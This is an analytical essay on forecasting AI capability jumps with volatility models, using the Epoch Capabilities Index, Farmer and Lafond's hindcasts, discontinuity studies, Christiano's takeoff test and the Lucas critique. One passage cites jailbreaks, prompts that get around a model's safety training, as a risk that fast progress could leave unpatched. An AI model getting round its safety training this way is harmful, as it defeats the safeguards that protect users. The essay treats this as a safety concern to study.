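# Can past volatility price a sudden acceleration caused by AI automating AI research?

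## How past fluctuations are turned into odds of a jump

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a trend line. Researchers score successive AI systems on a common scale, plot the scores against release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it. The line gives a best guess but not the odds of a surprise, such as AI systems gaining as much ability in one year as they usually gain in three. Companies and governments would have little time to adapt to such a jump.

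One way to estimate the odds of a jump comes from the study of other technologies, such as solar panels and computer chips. The forecaster measures how far past progress strayed from its trend, then calculates how often deviations like these would produce a jump of a given size. The "price" of the jump is the probability that a model assigns to a given gain within a given time. Critics object that the method leaves out the main risk, that AI systems begin to speed up their own development. The strength of this objection depends on the details of the method.

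### Putting AI progress on a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score for each model. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of the best available models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

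A quantity that doubles every seven months multiplies by about 3.3 each year. It curves upwards ever more steeply on an ordinary graph, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The best ECI score at each date already rises in a nearly straight line, so there is no need to take its logarithm. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that this score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the pace was slower for earlier kinds of model.

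Once the trend is straight, its drift is the average gain per year. A residual is the gap between an actual score and the fitted line. The volatility is the size of the random departures from the drift, usually expressed as a standard deviation per year. Some of that scatter comes from measurement error rather than progress. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, the estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the old margins of error.

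The ECI's units also call for some caution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the statistics behind the index, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope for the benchmark and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. Doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves the fit unchanged, so the size of a point is a convention. This alone doesn't affect the odds of a jump, because drift, volatility and the jump all scale by the same factor.

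The forum post *General capability* raises a harder objection by comparing the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals and the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. If a point near the top of the ECI represents more ability than a point lower down, noise measured on old models is a poor guide to noise in new ones. Ho and colleagues have a partial answer, because their capability scores follow the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the time horizon is measured in hours and minutes.

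### The random walk with drift

There are two common ways to add noise to a straight line, and they treat a lucky year differently. In a trend-plus-scatter model, the score in year t is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where μ is the drift and e(t) is that year's random departure. The departure leaves no trace. If the drift is 15 points and one year happens to bring 25, the forecast for the following year is a gain of only 5, back to the old line. Epoch AI's prediction bands for the ECI rest on a model of this sort.

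In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here n(t) is a shock, and shocks accumulate. After a 25-point gain in one year, the forecast gain for the next year is still 15 points, but the whole expected path is 10 points higher. This seems more natural for a technology, since engineers rarely lose a discovery once they have made it.

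Both models, in their usual form, assume stationary noise, meaning random departures whose distribution stays the same over time. In the random walk, the distribution of the yearly shocks stays the same, though the level of the series can wander anywhere. Without this assumption, the models could not use last decade's volatility to estimate next year's.

### How well the model forecasts other technologies

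The best-developed version of this approach is *How predictable is technological progress?* by the Oxford researchers Farmer and Lafond (2015). They collected cost records, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, for 66 technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, beer and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with its own drift and volatility.

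They tested their forecasts by hindcasting. They picked a past date, used only the five most recent yearly changes at that point to forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every feasible date gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

The model also predicts how wrong such forecasts should be. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The shocks of the coming τ years add up, and with volatility K they contribute a variance of τK². The estimated drift is off as well, with variance K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

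expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the typical error grows from about 1.1 times the volatility after one year to 3.2 times after five years and 10 times after twenty. At horizons longer than m years, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift.

This still treats K as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes, and a few calm years can make a technology look steadier than it is. Allowing for that means replacing the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a Student-t distribution, which assigns a higher probability to large errors. It has m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the fewer there are, the heavier its tails. At m = 5, the correction doubles the expected squared error.

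In the hindcasts, squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the errors were about twice the size that independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each shock spill over into the following year. With a spillover of 63%, the errors matched the predicted size at nearly all horizons, and after rescaling they followed the predicted Student-t curve. This choice is somewhat awkward because the average spillover in the individual series is only about 25%, and a model with that figure failed the same test. Most of the series are too short to show which figure is right.

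Two further results bear on sudden jumps. Forecasts improved as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 past changes, which is roughly what stationary noise would produce. If the process kept changing, older data would make the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond about 11 years, the forecasts were biased towards predicting faster progress than actually occurred, so these data show no sign of technologies systematically progressing faster than their trends. Some of the series contain structural breaks, dates at which the trend changed. The model has no separate term for them, so they count among the forecast errors, which stayed manageable.

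*Wright's law* adds a cause to the model by tying cost to cumulative production instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) ran the same kind of test on it. Surprisingly, Wright's law forecast only slightly better than the random walk. When one method's forecast was far off, the other's was usually far off in the same direction.

This is good evidence that the uncertainty of ordinary technologies can be forecast over a decade or two, but much weaker evidence about very rare years. The 53 series contain about a thousand yearly observations in total, too few to check a probability of one in a million. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in the shocks, but one of their checks used average squared errors. In their simulations, heavy tails raised those errors mostly at short horizons, and a one-year jump is at the shortest horizon in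 yearly data. They also chose the 53 technologies using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

### The odds of a 45-point year

The same method can be used to estimate the probability of an unlikely outcome. Farmer and Lafond used it to calculate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though costs had been falling by about 10% a year. An AI version needs a drift, a volatility and a jump.

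As an illustration, assume a drift of 15 ECI points a year and a volatility of 5, both close to the historical estimates. The measured drift is 14, and the thirteen record-setting scores that Epoch AI lists between September 2024 and June 2026 give a volatility of roughly four to five points if they are treated as a random walk.

A jump here means a gain of at least 45 points in one year, equal to three years' progress at the usual pace. The largest twelve-month gain since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 was about 20 points, and the total gain from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 36 points.

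The drift supplies 15 of the 45 points, so noise has to supply the other 30, which is six times the volatility. If the noise is normal, the chance of an upward shock that large is about one in a billion. If it follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 5, the chance is about one in 215, or 0.46%.

The two answers differ by a factor of nearly five million, although both use the same drift and the same figure of 5 for the spread. They differ because large shocks become rare much faster under normal noise, where doubling a shock from three standard deviations to six cuts its probability from about one in 740 to one in a billion. Far out in the tail of a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, doubling a shock only divides its probability by about eight. The Student-t distribution is also wider overall, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Narrowing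 it to a standard deviation of 5 lowers the chance of the jump to about 0.1%, which is still a million times the normal figure.

The 0.46% does not depend on believing that AI progress is unusually wild. Ignorance about the volatility has much the same effect. Keep the noise normal, but suppose the forecaster has estimated the 15 and the 5 from a handful of yearly changes, and apply Farmer and Lafond's error formula without the spillover:

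| Illustrative assumption about the noise | Chance of gaining at least 45 points in a year |
|---|---|
| Normal, drift 15 and volatility 5 known exactly | about 1 in a billion |
| Normal, both estimated from 16 yearly changes | about 1 in 60,000 |
| Normal, both estimated from 5 yearly changes | about 1 in 370 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 5 | about 1 in 215 |
| Normal, volatility 11.4 | about 1 in 235 |

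The last row uses another pattern in the cost data. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically, with volatility rising by about 0.76 for each unit of drift across their sample. A drift of 15 therefore gives a volatility of a little over 11. Nobody has shown that this relation holds for a benchmark index, and the ECI has looked steadier than that so far, but its current trend is only two years old.

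The one-in-a-billion figure therefore deserves very little trust, because it requires knowing the volatility exactly and assuming a tail that no dataset of this size could verify. Given the short record, odds between one in a few hundred and one in a few thousand seem more reasonable, but even that range depends on choices that the data barely constrain.

Every row of the table, however, assumes that next year comes from the same process as the past years. Heavier tails make an extreme year more likely within that process, but they don't account for a change in the process itself. People did most of the AI research that produced the past scores, and that may already be changing. Ho and colleagues mention the automation of AI research as a hypothesised route to rapid acceleration. METR has estimated that AI research inside Anthropic now runs about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, as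 the commentator thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The table doesn't show how the odds would change if AI started doing the research that produces the trend.

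## Three kinds of sudden progress: an outlier, a faster trend and feedback

If the ECI rose by 45 points in a year, that could be a lucky year, the start of a lasting faster trend, or an acceleration that is still building. The three would look alike that year but lead to very different progress in later years. A small change to the random walk with drift can describe each one.

### An equation for each process

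An outlier is one unusually large gain, after which the old drift resumes. The equation is the ordinary random walk,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

and one year's shock n(t) happens to be very large. The process itself hasn't changed, so the best forecast for the following year's gain is still μ.

A growth-rate change is a lasting change in the drift. From some date T onwards, the drift is μ + δ instead of μ:

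y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + δ·s(t) + n(t),

where s(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The date T is a structural break. A permanently larger research budget could cause one, as could a new technique that keeps yielding improvements for years.

With feedback, the drift depends on the level that the series has already reached:

y(t) = y(t−1) + a + b·(y(t−1) − y(0)) + n(t).

Here a is the drift at the starting level y(0), and b is positive, so each point gained adds b points to the next year's expected gain. Under this linear rule, the simplest version, the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. It can if the drift rises more steeply than in proportion to the level.

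The shape of the capability curve can't establish feedback alone, because feedback is a claim about causes. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) describes capability as a curve C(t), whose first derivative C′(t) is the speed of improvement and whose second derivative C″(t) is its acceleration. A positive C″ means progress is speeding up, but research budgets that grow every year could produce the same curve without AI's help. A lucky shock has different effects in the two cases. With feedback of b = 0.5, an extra 10 points this year adds another 5 points to next year's gain, whereas it adds nothing to that gain if growing budgets drive the acceleration.

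All three equations use the scale on which the old trend is a straight line, so the steady doubling of METR's time horizon doesn't count as acceleration here.

### A three-year example

Take the illustrative drift of 15 ECI points a year and compare an outlier of 30 extra points in the first year, a doubling of the drift, and a drift that grows by half each year. Leaving out all other noise, the cumulative gains are:

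| Process | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Gain in year 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drift, no surprise | 15 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Outlier | 45 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Growth-rate change | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Feedback | 22.5 | 56 | 107 | 51 |

The feedback row comes from setting a to 22.5 and b to 0.5, and assuming that feedback was too weak to matter before the first year. If the same rule had always applied, the three gains before the start would have been about 7, 10 and 15 points instead of 15 each, and the upward bend would already be visible.

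After two years, the totals are within 4 points of each other, which is less than the assumed volatility of 5 points a year. Someone who knew only the starting level and the level two years later could not tell which process produced the change. After three years, the totals are 15 to 17 points apart, but with noisy data it would take longer to tell the processes apart reliably.

The first year is a poor guide to what follows. With normal noise and a volatility of 5, the outlier is a shock of six standard deviations. The doubled drift produces a first-year gain three standard deviations above the old trend, and under the old process a gain at least that large would occur about once in 740 years. The feedback path ends up highest, but its first-year gain is only one and a half standard deviations above trend, and a gain at least that large would occur by chance about one year in fifteen.

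Higher drift alone, without heavy tails, makes a 45-point year much more likely. The probability was about one in a billion under the old drift with normal noise. Under the doubled drift, it is about one in 740 in any given year. On the feedback path, it is about 80% by the third year, when the expected gain is already 51 points.

An outlier and a growth-rate change also affect forecast errors differently. After an outlier, a forecaster who knows the drift and volatility still has a typical error of 5 points one year ahead and about 9 points three years ahead. After a growth-rate change, the forecaster has to learn the new drift from scratch. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a typical error of about 17 points three years ahead if the forecaster has only one year of data on the new drift. The old data still help to estimate the volatility, provided that the noise hasn't changed too.

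Feedback magnifies shocks because every past error in the level grows by half each year. Even a forecaster who knows a and b exactly has a typical error of about 14 points after three years and 34 after five, compared with 11 after five for the ordinary random walk. In practice, b is also unknown. A drift that grows by 40% a year and one that grows by 60% produce first-year gains of 21 and 24 points, which are almost impossible to tell apart, but their five-year totals are about 230 and 379.

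The most useful comparison for anyone who has to respond may be how long the next 45 points take. Starting from the end of the second year, they take three years after an outlier, eighteen months after the growth-rate change, and about eleven months with feedback. A year later, the first two figures are unchanged, but the third has fallen to about seven months. An outlier comes without warning, but people then have as much time as before to deal with each further step. Feedback gives some early warning, but each year spent waiting for a clearer signal leaves less time to deal with the steps that follow.

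A textbook by the AI safety organisation CeSIA illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Developers currently find these weaknesses and patch them in the next version. If progress were fast enough, a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the patch was ready, so developers might have to fix every weakness before release. The textbook also distinguishes speed from continuity, since progress can be very fast without any sudden jump. The feedback path in the example has no such jump.

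### Jumps in the historical record

The largest attempt to count sudden jumps in past technologies is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, bridge spans and computer chess. A discontinuity is progress far above what an extrapolation of the past trend would give. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures it in years:

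size = (progress since the last data point ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last data point.

If a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the previous rate, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate above 10 years and large above 100.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than 10 years, and 15 had at least one of more than 100. Many of these came from trends so noisy or sparse that a departure from the best-fitting line wasn't very surprising. AI Impacts therefore separately judged which were "robust", meaning clear departures from a well-established trend. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years. They include nuclear weapons, which were equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per unit of weight, and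 the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a discontinuity of more than 10 years.

AI Impacts found an average of about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of each trend. It looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so this rate is more a loose upper bound than an estimate for technology in general. In its sample, 32% of trends had a large robust discontinuity. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower share. From 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies, it estimates that about 4 of the 50, or 8%, would show a large robust one, and adds that this may still be too high.

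The study's findings about growth rates matter more for the choice between an outlier and a faster trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new ceramic material produced a 140-year discontinuity. Progress afterwards averaged 5.7 kelvin a year. The annual gain in aircraft speed records rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour, starting with a 19-year discontinuity in 1956.

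If this pattern is real, a big surprise is often the start of a faster trend, and a random walk that returns to the old drift the next year will underestimate later progress. But 14 out of 15 is how often a sharp change in growth came with a jump, and a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs the probability that faster growth will follow. The study found 88 discontinuities of more than 10 years, and we can infer only that at least 14 of them coincided with a sharp change in growth. Grace also calls this a quick observation and notes that nobody measured it carefully.

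Faster growth can also appear without a discontinuity. Land speed records were improving by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards, yet no single record was more than 10 years ahead of the long-run linear trend. Fast growth doesn't always last. The height of the tallest Egyptian pyramid rose from 62.5 metres, with the Pyramid of Djoser, to 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

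Whether a jump in ship size looks like an outlier depends on the curve that the researcher expects. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. However, the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola also implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but the Great Eastern remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years.

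In the three-year example, AI Impacts' formula gives first-year discontinuities of 2 years for the outlier, 1 year for the doubled drift and half a year for feedback. None comes close to the 10-year threshold. To reach it in one year, the ECI would have to gain 165 points, more than four times the total gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The formula measures discontinuities in years of progress at the old rate, so a faster trend needs a larger jump to pass the threshold. A superconductor could pass it with a rise of a few kelvin because the old trend was so slow. The absence of discontinuities from an AI trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing alarming has happened.

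When a faster growth mode appears, the researchers also reset the baseline, usually by starting a new trend at the third point. The doubled drift would then stop registering as a surprise. If they kept updating the baseline to the latest year's pace, the feedback path would show a discontinuity of half a year every year, however fast progress became. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) says that a loop in which AI improves AI "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts doubts that such a loop would come to dominate, since positive feedback is common and rarely dominates, but says that good quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind. The historical rate of discontinuities can't settle whether the loop would dominate, because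 it measures a different kind of event.

### Christiano's doubling test

Researchers often use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for its speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The same rule applies to other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff means an economy growing far faster than any in modern history, and the test is about whether there is a period of warning.

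Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for cases in which the economy doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two, so a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent in economic history. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, although the data for that period are very sparse.

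Applying the example to ECI scores requires an assumption, because doubling an ECI score has no clear meaning. Suppose, for illustration, that world output doubles each time the score rises by some fixed number of points. A one-year doubling can then come first only if one year's gain exceeds the gain of every complete four-year period before it. At the old drift, the score rises 60 points in four years. The outlier's 45 points are fewer than that, and so are the doubled drift's 30 points a year. The feedback path gains 51 points in its third year, but it gained 86 over the previous four years. All three processes therefore count as slow on this test, even the outlier, a jump to which the normal noise model gives a probability of one in a billion.

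The feedback path would stay slow on the one-year test indefinitely, because the drift would have to grow by about 93% a year for one year's gain to exceed that of the previous four combined. The two-year test can give a different result. By year five, the latest two years bring 190 points, while the eight years before them bring only 182. If output took 185 points to double, the path would count as fast on the two-year test but slow on the one-year test.

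World output also includes everything people produce without AI, which can make steady AI progress look sudden. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. A reply, evidently by Christiano, works through a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and with some growth in human output the total just about doubles.

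Tripling is therefore roughly the dividing line. If AI output quadrupled every year, the takeoff would be fast even though the drift of log output would be constant, with no outlier, change in growth rate or feedback. In the same reply, its author raises their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, almost all of it in scenarios close to the line, and expects that some reasonable ways of valuing AI's output would give a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

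## Does past volatility carry over when the mechanism changes?

All the estimates for a 45-point year assume an unchanged process. Critics think this assumption fails in the one case that matters most, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The volatility of past AI progress describes research by people.
2. If AI systems take over the research, the process behind the progress changes.
3. A distribution fitted before a change applies only if no change occurs.
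4. The price it gives for a jump therefore omits the risk of most concern.

### Moore's law and faster engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes that human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout recorded history. Companies could hire more researchers and give them better tools, but they couldn't hire one with three times the usual brain volume. Past trends in technology, and the scatter around them, therefore come from a period when one major input to research barely changed. That includes the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used and most of the ECI's history.

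Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months. He recalls seeing a chart that extended the law to computers with a billion times the power of a human brain, and asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why the line would stay straight once such machines existed. Kurzweil replied that those machines would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He thinks the speed of chip progress depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should produce faster progress.

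Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose computers double in speed after every 18 months of the researchers' own time, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so the whole infinite series takes 36 months. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, since physical limits would stop the series, but he does expect that research would go substantially faster. He asks whether minds a million times faster than ours, which would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

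A large enough change in the researchers would presumably change the trend, even if factories and experiments slowed them down. But an AI system that writes code for human researchers is a much smaller change, and we can't tell from the example whether the old trend would survive it.

### Why a good track record doesn't protect a forecast

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. Their forecasting models contained a Phillips curve, an observed trade-off in which higher inflation went together with lower unemployment and higher output. Some drew the conclusion that a government could buy a permanent boom with permanent inflation. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted the data. A simplified version of his example is:

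output = normal output + c × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then lifts output 1% above normal, and a statistician with several years of such data will find a dependable relation between inflation and output. If the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to normal. The statistician calculated correctly, but the relation depended on expected inflation, which nobody needed to measure while it stayed at 2%.

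Economists call this the Lucas critique. The errors can be large. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could have about seven times as much effect if firms expected it to be brief rather than lasting. His conclusion also limits what hindcasts can prove. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts can't show how their error formula would perform if something that stayed constant throughout their data began to change.

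However, Lucas only partly supports the critics. His logic carries over to AI research, but his parameters shift because people change their decisions when they expect a different policy, whereas automation would change who does the research. He also thought his critique only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. In a footnote, he wrote that shifts in production due to technological change are probably well described by a random walk, which is close to the model the critics attack.

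The "peso problem" in finance is a case where the past data contain no example of the change. Mexico kept the peso's exchange rate fixed for more than 20 years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much higher interest than comparable American ones. Milton Friedman, usually credited with the idea, reasoned that the gap reflected fear of a devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that a possible outcome can be so unlike present conditions that market prices look flawed when they aren't. *Peso Problems*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, defines the problem more formally as a potential for discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks.

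A forecaster who measured the peso's volatility during the fixed-rate years would have found almost none, and would have given a 46% fall almost no chance. But twenty years without a devaluation are weak evidence that the risk was low. Even with a 14% chance of devaluation every year, there would have been a 5% chance of going twenty years without one. AI records are shorter, and the chance of a change probably hasn't been constant. The AI systems of 2023 weren't capable of taking over AI research, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

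The people who demanded higher interest were evidently using information that the exchange rate didn't contain. For AI, the equivalent would be information about how much of the research AI systems do. Without such information, anyone who predicts a change of mechanism can use the peso problem to explain away each year in which the change doesn't happen.

### Extreme events with a different cause

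Heavier tails give extreme outcomes more probability without requiring any theory of AI research, but they may not be enough to estimate the probability of a sudden acceleration. Many natural and social phenomena have heavy tails. Earthquake sizes, for example, roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events falls off slowly as size increases. On the usual interpretation, a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop, so the same mechanism produces both.

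In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Didier Sornette (2009) argues that some extreme events are larger than the sizes of smaller ones would predict. He calls these events dragon-kings and argues that they come from a different mechanism, often because positive feedback has amplified them. For example, Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would predict, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government.

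His example from finance is closer to the problem of pricing a jump. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a one-in-a-billion probability and occur about once in four million years. Markets around the world have had many crashes of that size or larger within a few decades. The estimate is wrong because large losses during a crash are not independent.

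A 45-point year on the ECI could happen in a similar way, through three successive four-month gains of 15 points. With the drift of 15 points a year and normal, independent noise of 5, the probability of one such gain is about one in 3,800, and of three in a row about one in 50 billion. But if the first gain speeds up the research behind the second, the gains are not independent, and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

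Experiments on epilepsy provide some of the best evidence that a new population of extremes can appear when conditions change. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes one in which nine rats received a low dose of a drug that causes convulsions, and the sizes of their seizures followed a power law. Another 19 rats received the highest dose they could tolerate, and their seizures also included a separate group of very large ones. Nobody could have estimated how common those were by fitting a heavier tail to the first nine rats' seizures.

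Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Janczura and Weron, whose work Sornette and Ouillon summarise, examined runs of losses on the Nasdaq. When they fitted a curve to all the runs, most of the largest 10% were too big for it, but when they fitted it only to the upper tail, none of the largest stood out. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the evidence is inconclusive in several fields, and that researchers still dispute whether earthquakes include any dragon-kings. Unlike the automation of AI research, financial crashes are plentiful in past data, so a forecaster can learn how often they occur.

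The critics' conclusion holds if such a mechanism could exist and the fitted distribution doesn't account for it. The Student-t distribution's 0.46% probability could be too low, too high, or roughly right by luck, but news about automation wouldn't change it. If AI systems took over half of a company's research tomorrow, the figure would stay at 0.46% until the scores moved.

### Past records already contain new mechanisms

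Technologies often change how they work, and past data reflect this. Some of AI Impacts' trends contain sharp changes of pace, and some of Farmer and Lafond's cost series contain structural breaks. Volatility estimated by pooling forecast errors from many technologies therefore includes some allowance for new mechanisms, even though no forecaster predicted them.

Letting a model's parameters change over time can greatly raise the estimated chance of a jump. Lucas describes a method by the economists Cooley and Prescott in which the parameters follow a random walk. Suppose the ECI's drift starts at 15 points a year and moves up or down at random, typically by 5 points each year, on top of the usual noise of 5. The chance of a 45-point gain is then about one in 90,000 in the first year and, because changes in the drift accumulate, about one in 140 by the fifth. If the drift stayed fixed, the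 chance would be about one in a billion each year. Both calculations use only normal distributions and include no feedback.

Past volatility therefore reflects some changes of mechanism. It leaves out changes unlike those in the cost data, such as a technology beginning to do its own research, which none of the technologies in the data had done.

The allowance also assumes that the drift moves at random, so it is as likely to fall as to rise, and a rise this year doesn't make another more likely next year. With feedback, each rise in capability pushes the drift up again. Lucas accepted that random parameters could improve short-term forecasts, but warned that ignoring the systematic causes of change would lead to "large, unpredictable errors" over longer periods. A forecaster can use pooled errors to allow for some of the surprise in the first year, but this method will underestimate the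 surprise in later years if feedback is strong.

### Computers have long helped to design computers

Chip design is a more direct challenge, because it has had a feedback loop for decades. Better chips made better design tools possible, which helped engineers make better chips. Yudkowsky mentions that the largest processors of his time had more than two billion transistors, far too many for engineers to lay out without computers. Yet Moore's law never accelerated. When he wrote, transistor density was still following its trend, while a related trend in the speed of individual processors had broken down in 2004.

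One reply is that the tools took over only part of the work, and engineers still had to do the rest at human speed. This is reasonable, but the same limit applies to AI research for as long as people do an important part of it.

Alternatively, the feedback may have been real but offset by something else. Each generation of chips may have been harder to design than the last, in which case the line would have bent downwards without the better tools. A straight line is consistent with both this and feedback too weak to matter. Intel also put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation. Yudkowsky considers that the company may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's law, which would make the line's straightness partly a result of Intel's budget decisions. He didn't see how to check this with the data available.

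He also argues that rising difficulty can't be a general protection against acceleration. If the difficulty of improving chips rose so quickly that even much faster researchers couldn't speed up progress, human engineers' progress should already have been slowing. It would be an odd coincidence if the difficulty jumped just as AI systems took over. I don't think this is decisive, because Intel's growing research effort could have concealed a steep rise in difficulty.

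### Feedback that is already in the drift

AI systems already help with AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. Some of the ECI's recent rise of 14 points a year may therefore come from this help, and anyone who adds a separate term for feedback could count it twice.

This is a fair warning about double counting, but a drift reflects only the help that AI gave during the years of the data. If AI doubled the speed of research throughout those years, and progress rose in proportion, then 7 of the 14 points came from AI. If the help stays at that level, 14 points remains the right forecast. If it grows until research runs at four times its unaided speed, the drift rises to 28 points, which no one could have predicted from the old average.

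The objection does weaken the claim that past volatility describes research by people. The more AI contributed to recent scores, the more we can learn from them about AI-assisted research, although we can't learn much from a couple of years of data.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on when the past applies

People have often claimed that the old rules no longer apply. The economist Robin Hanson gave the dotcom boom as an example in a 2008 blog post and predicted that people would make similar excuses for treating advanced AI as an exception. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the issue at length later that year.

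Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar past cases (the reference class) and setting aside the details that make the present case seem special. There is good evidence that this works in everyday planning. Yudkowsky's 2010 post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier work, they correctly said that they usually finished one day before the deadline.

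Yudkowsky accepts this result but thinks it depends on having many past cases that resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. He compares it to drawing balls from the same barrel. Self-improving AI has no such barrel, and people who want to take the outside view choose very different reference classes:

- Kurzweil chose Moore's law, which implies that the trend continues.
- Hanson chose the few past shifts to much faster growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry.
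- A forum user called taw chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true.
- Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

Past cases can't settle the argument when deciding which cases to use already depends on a theory of how AI will develop. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

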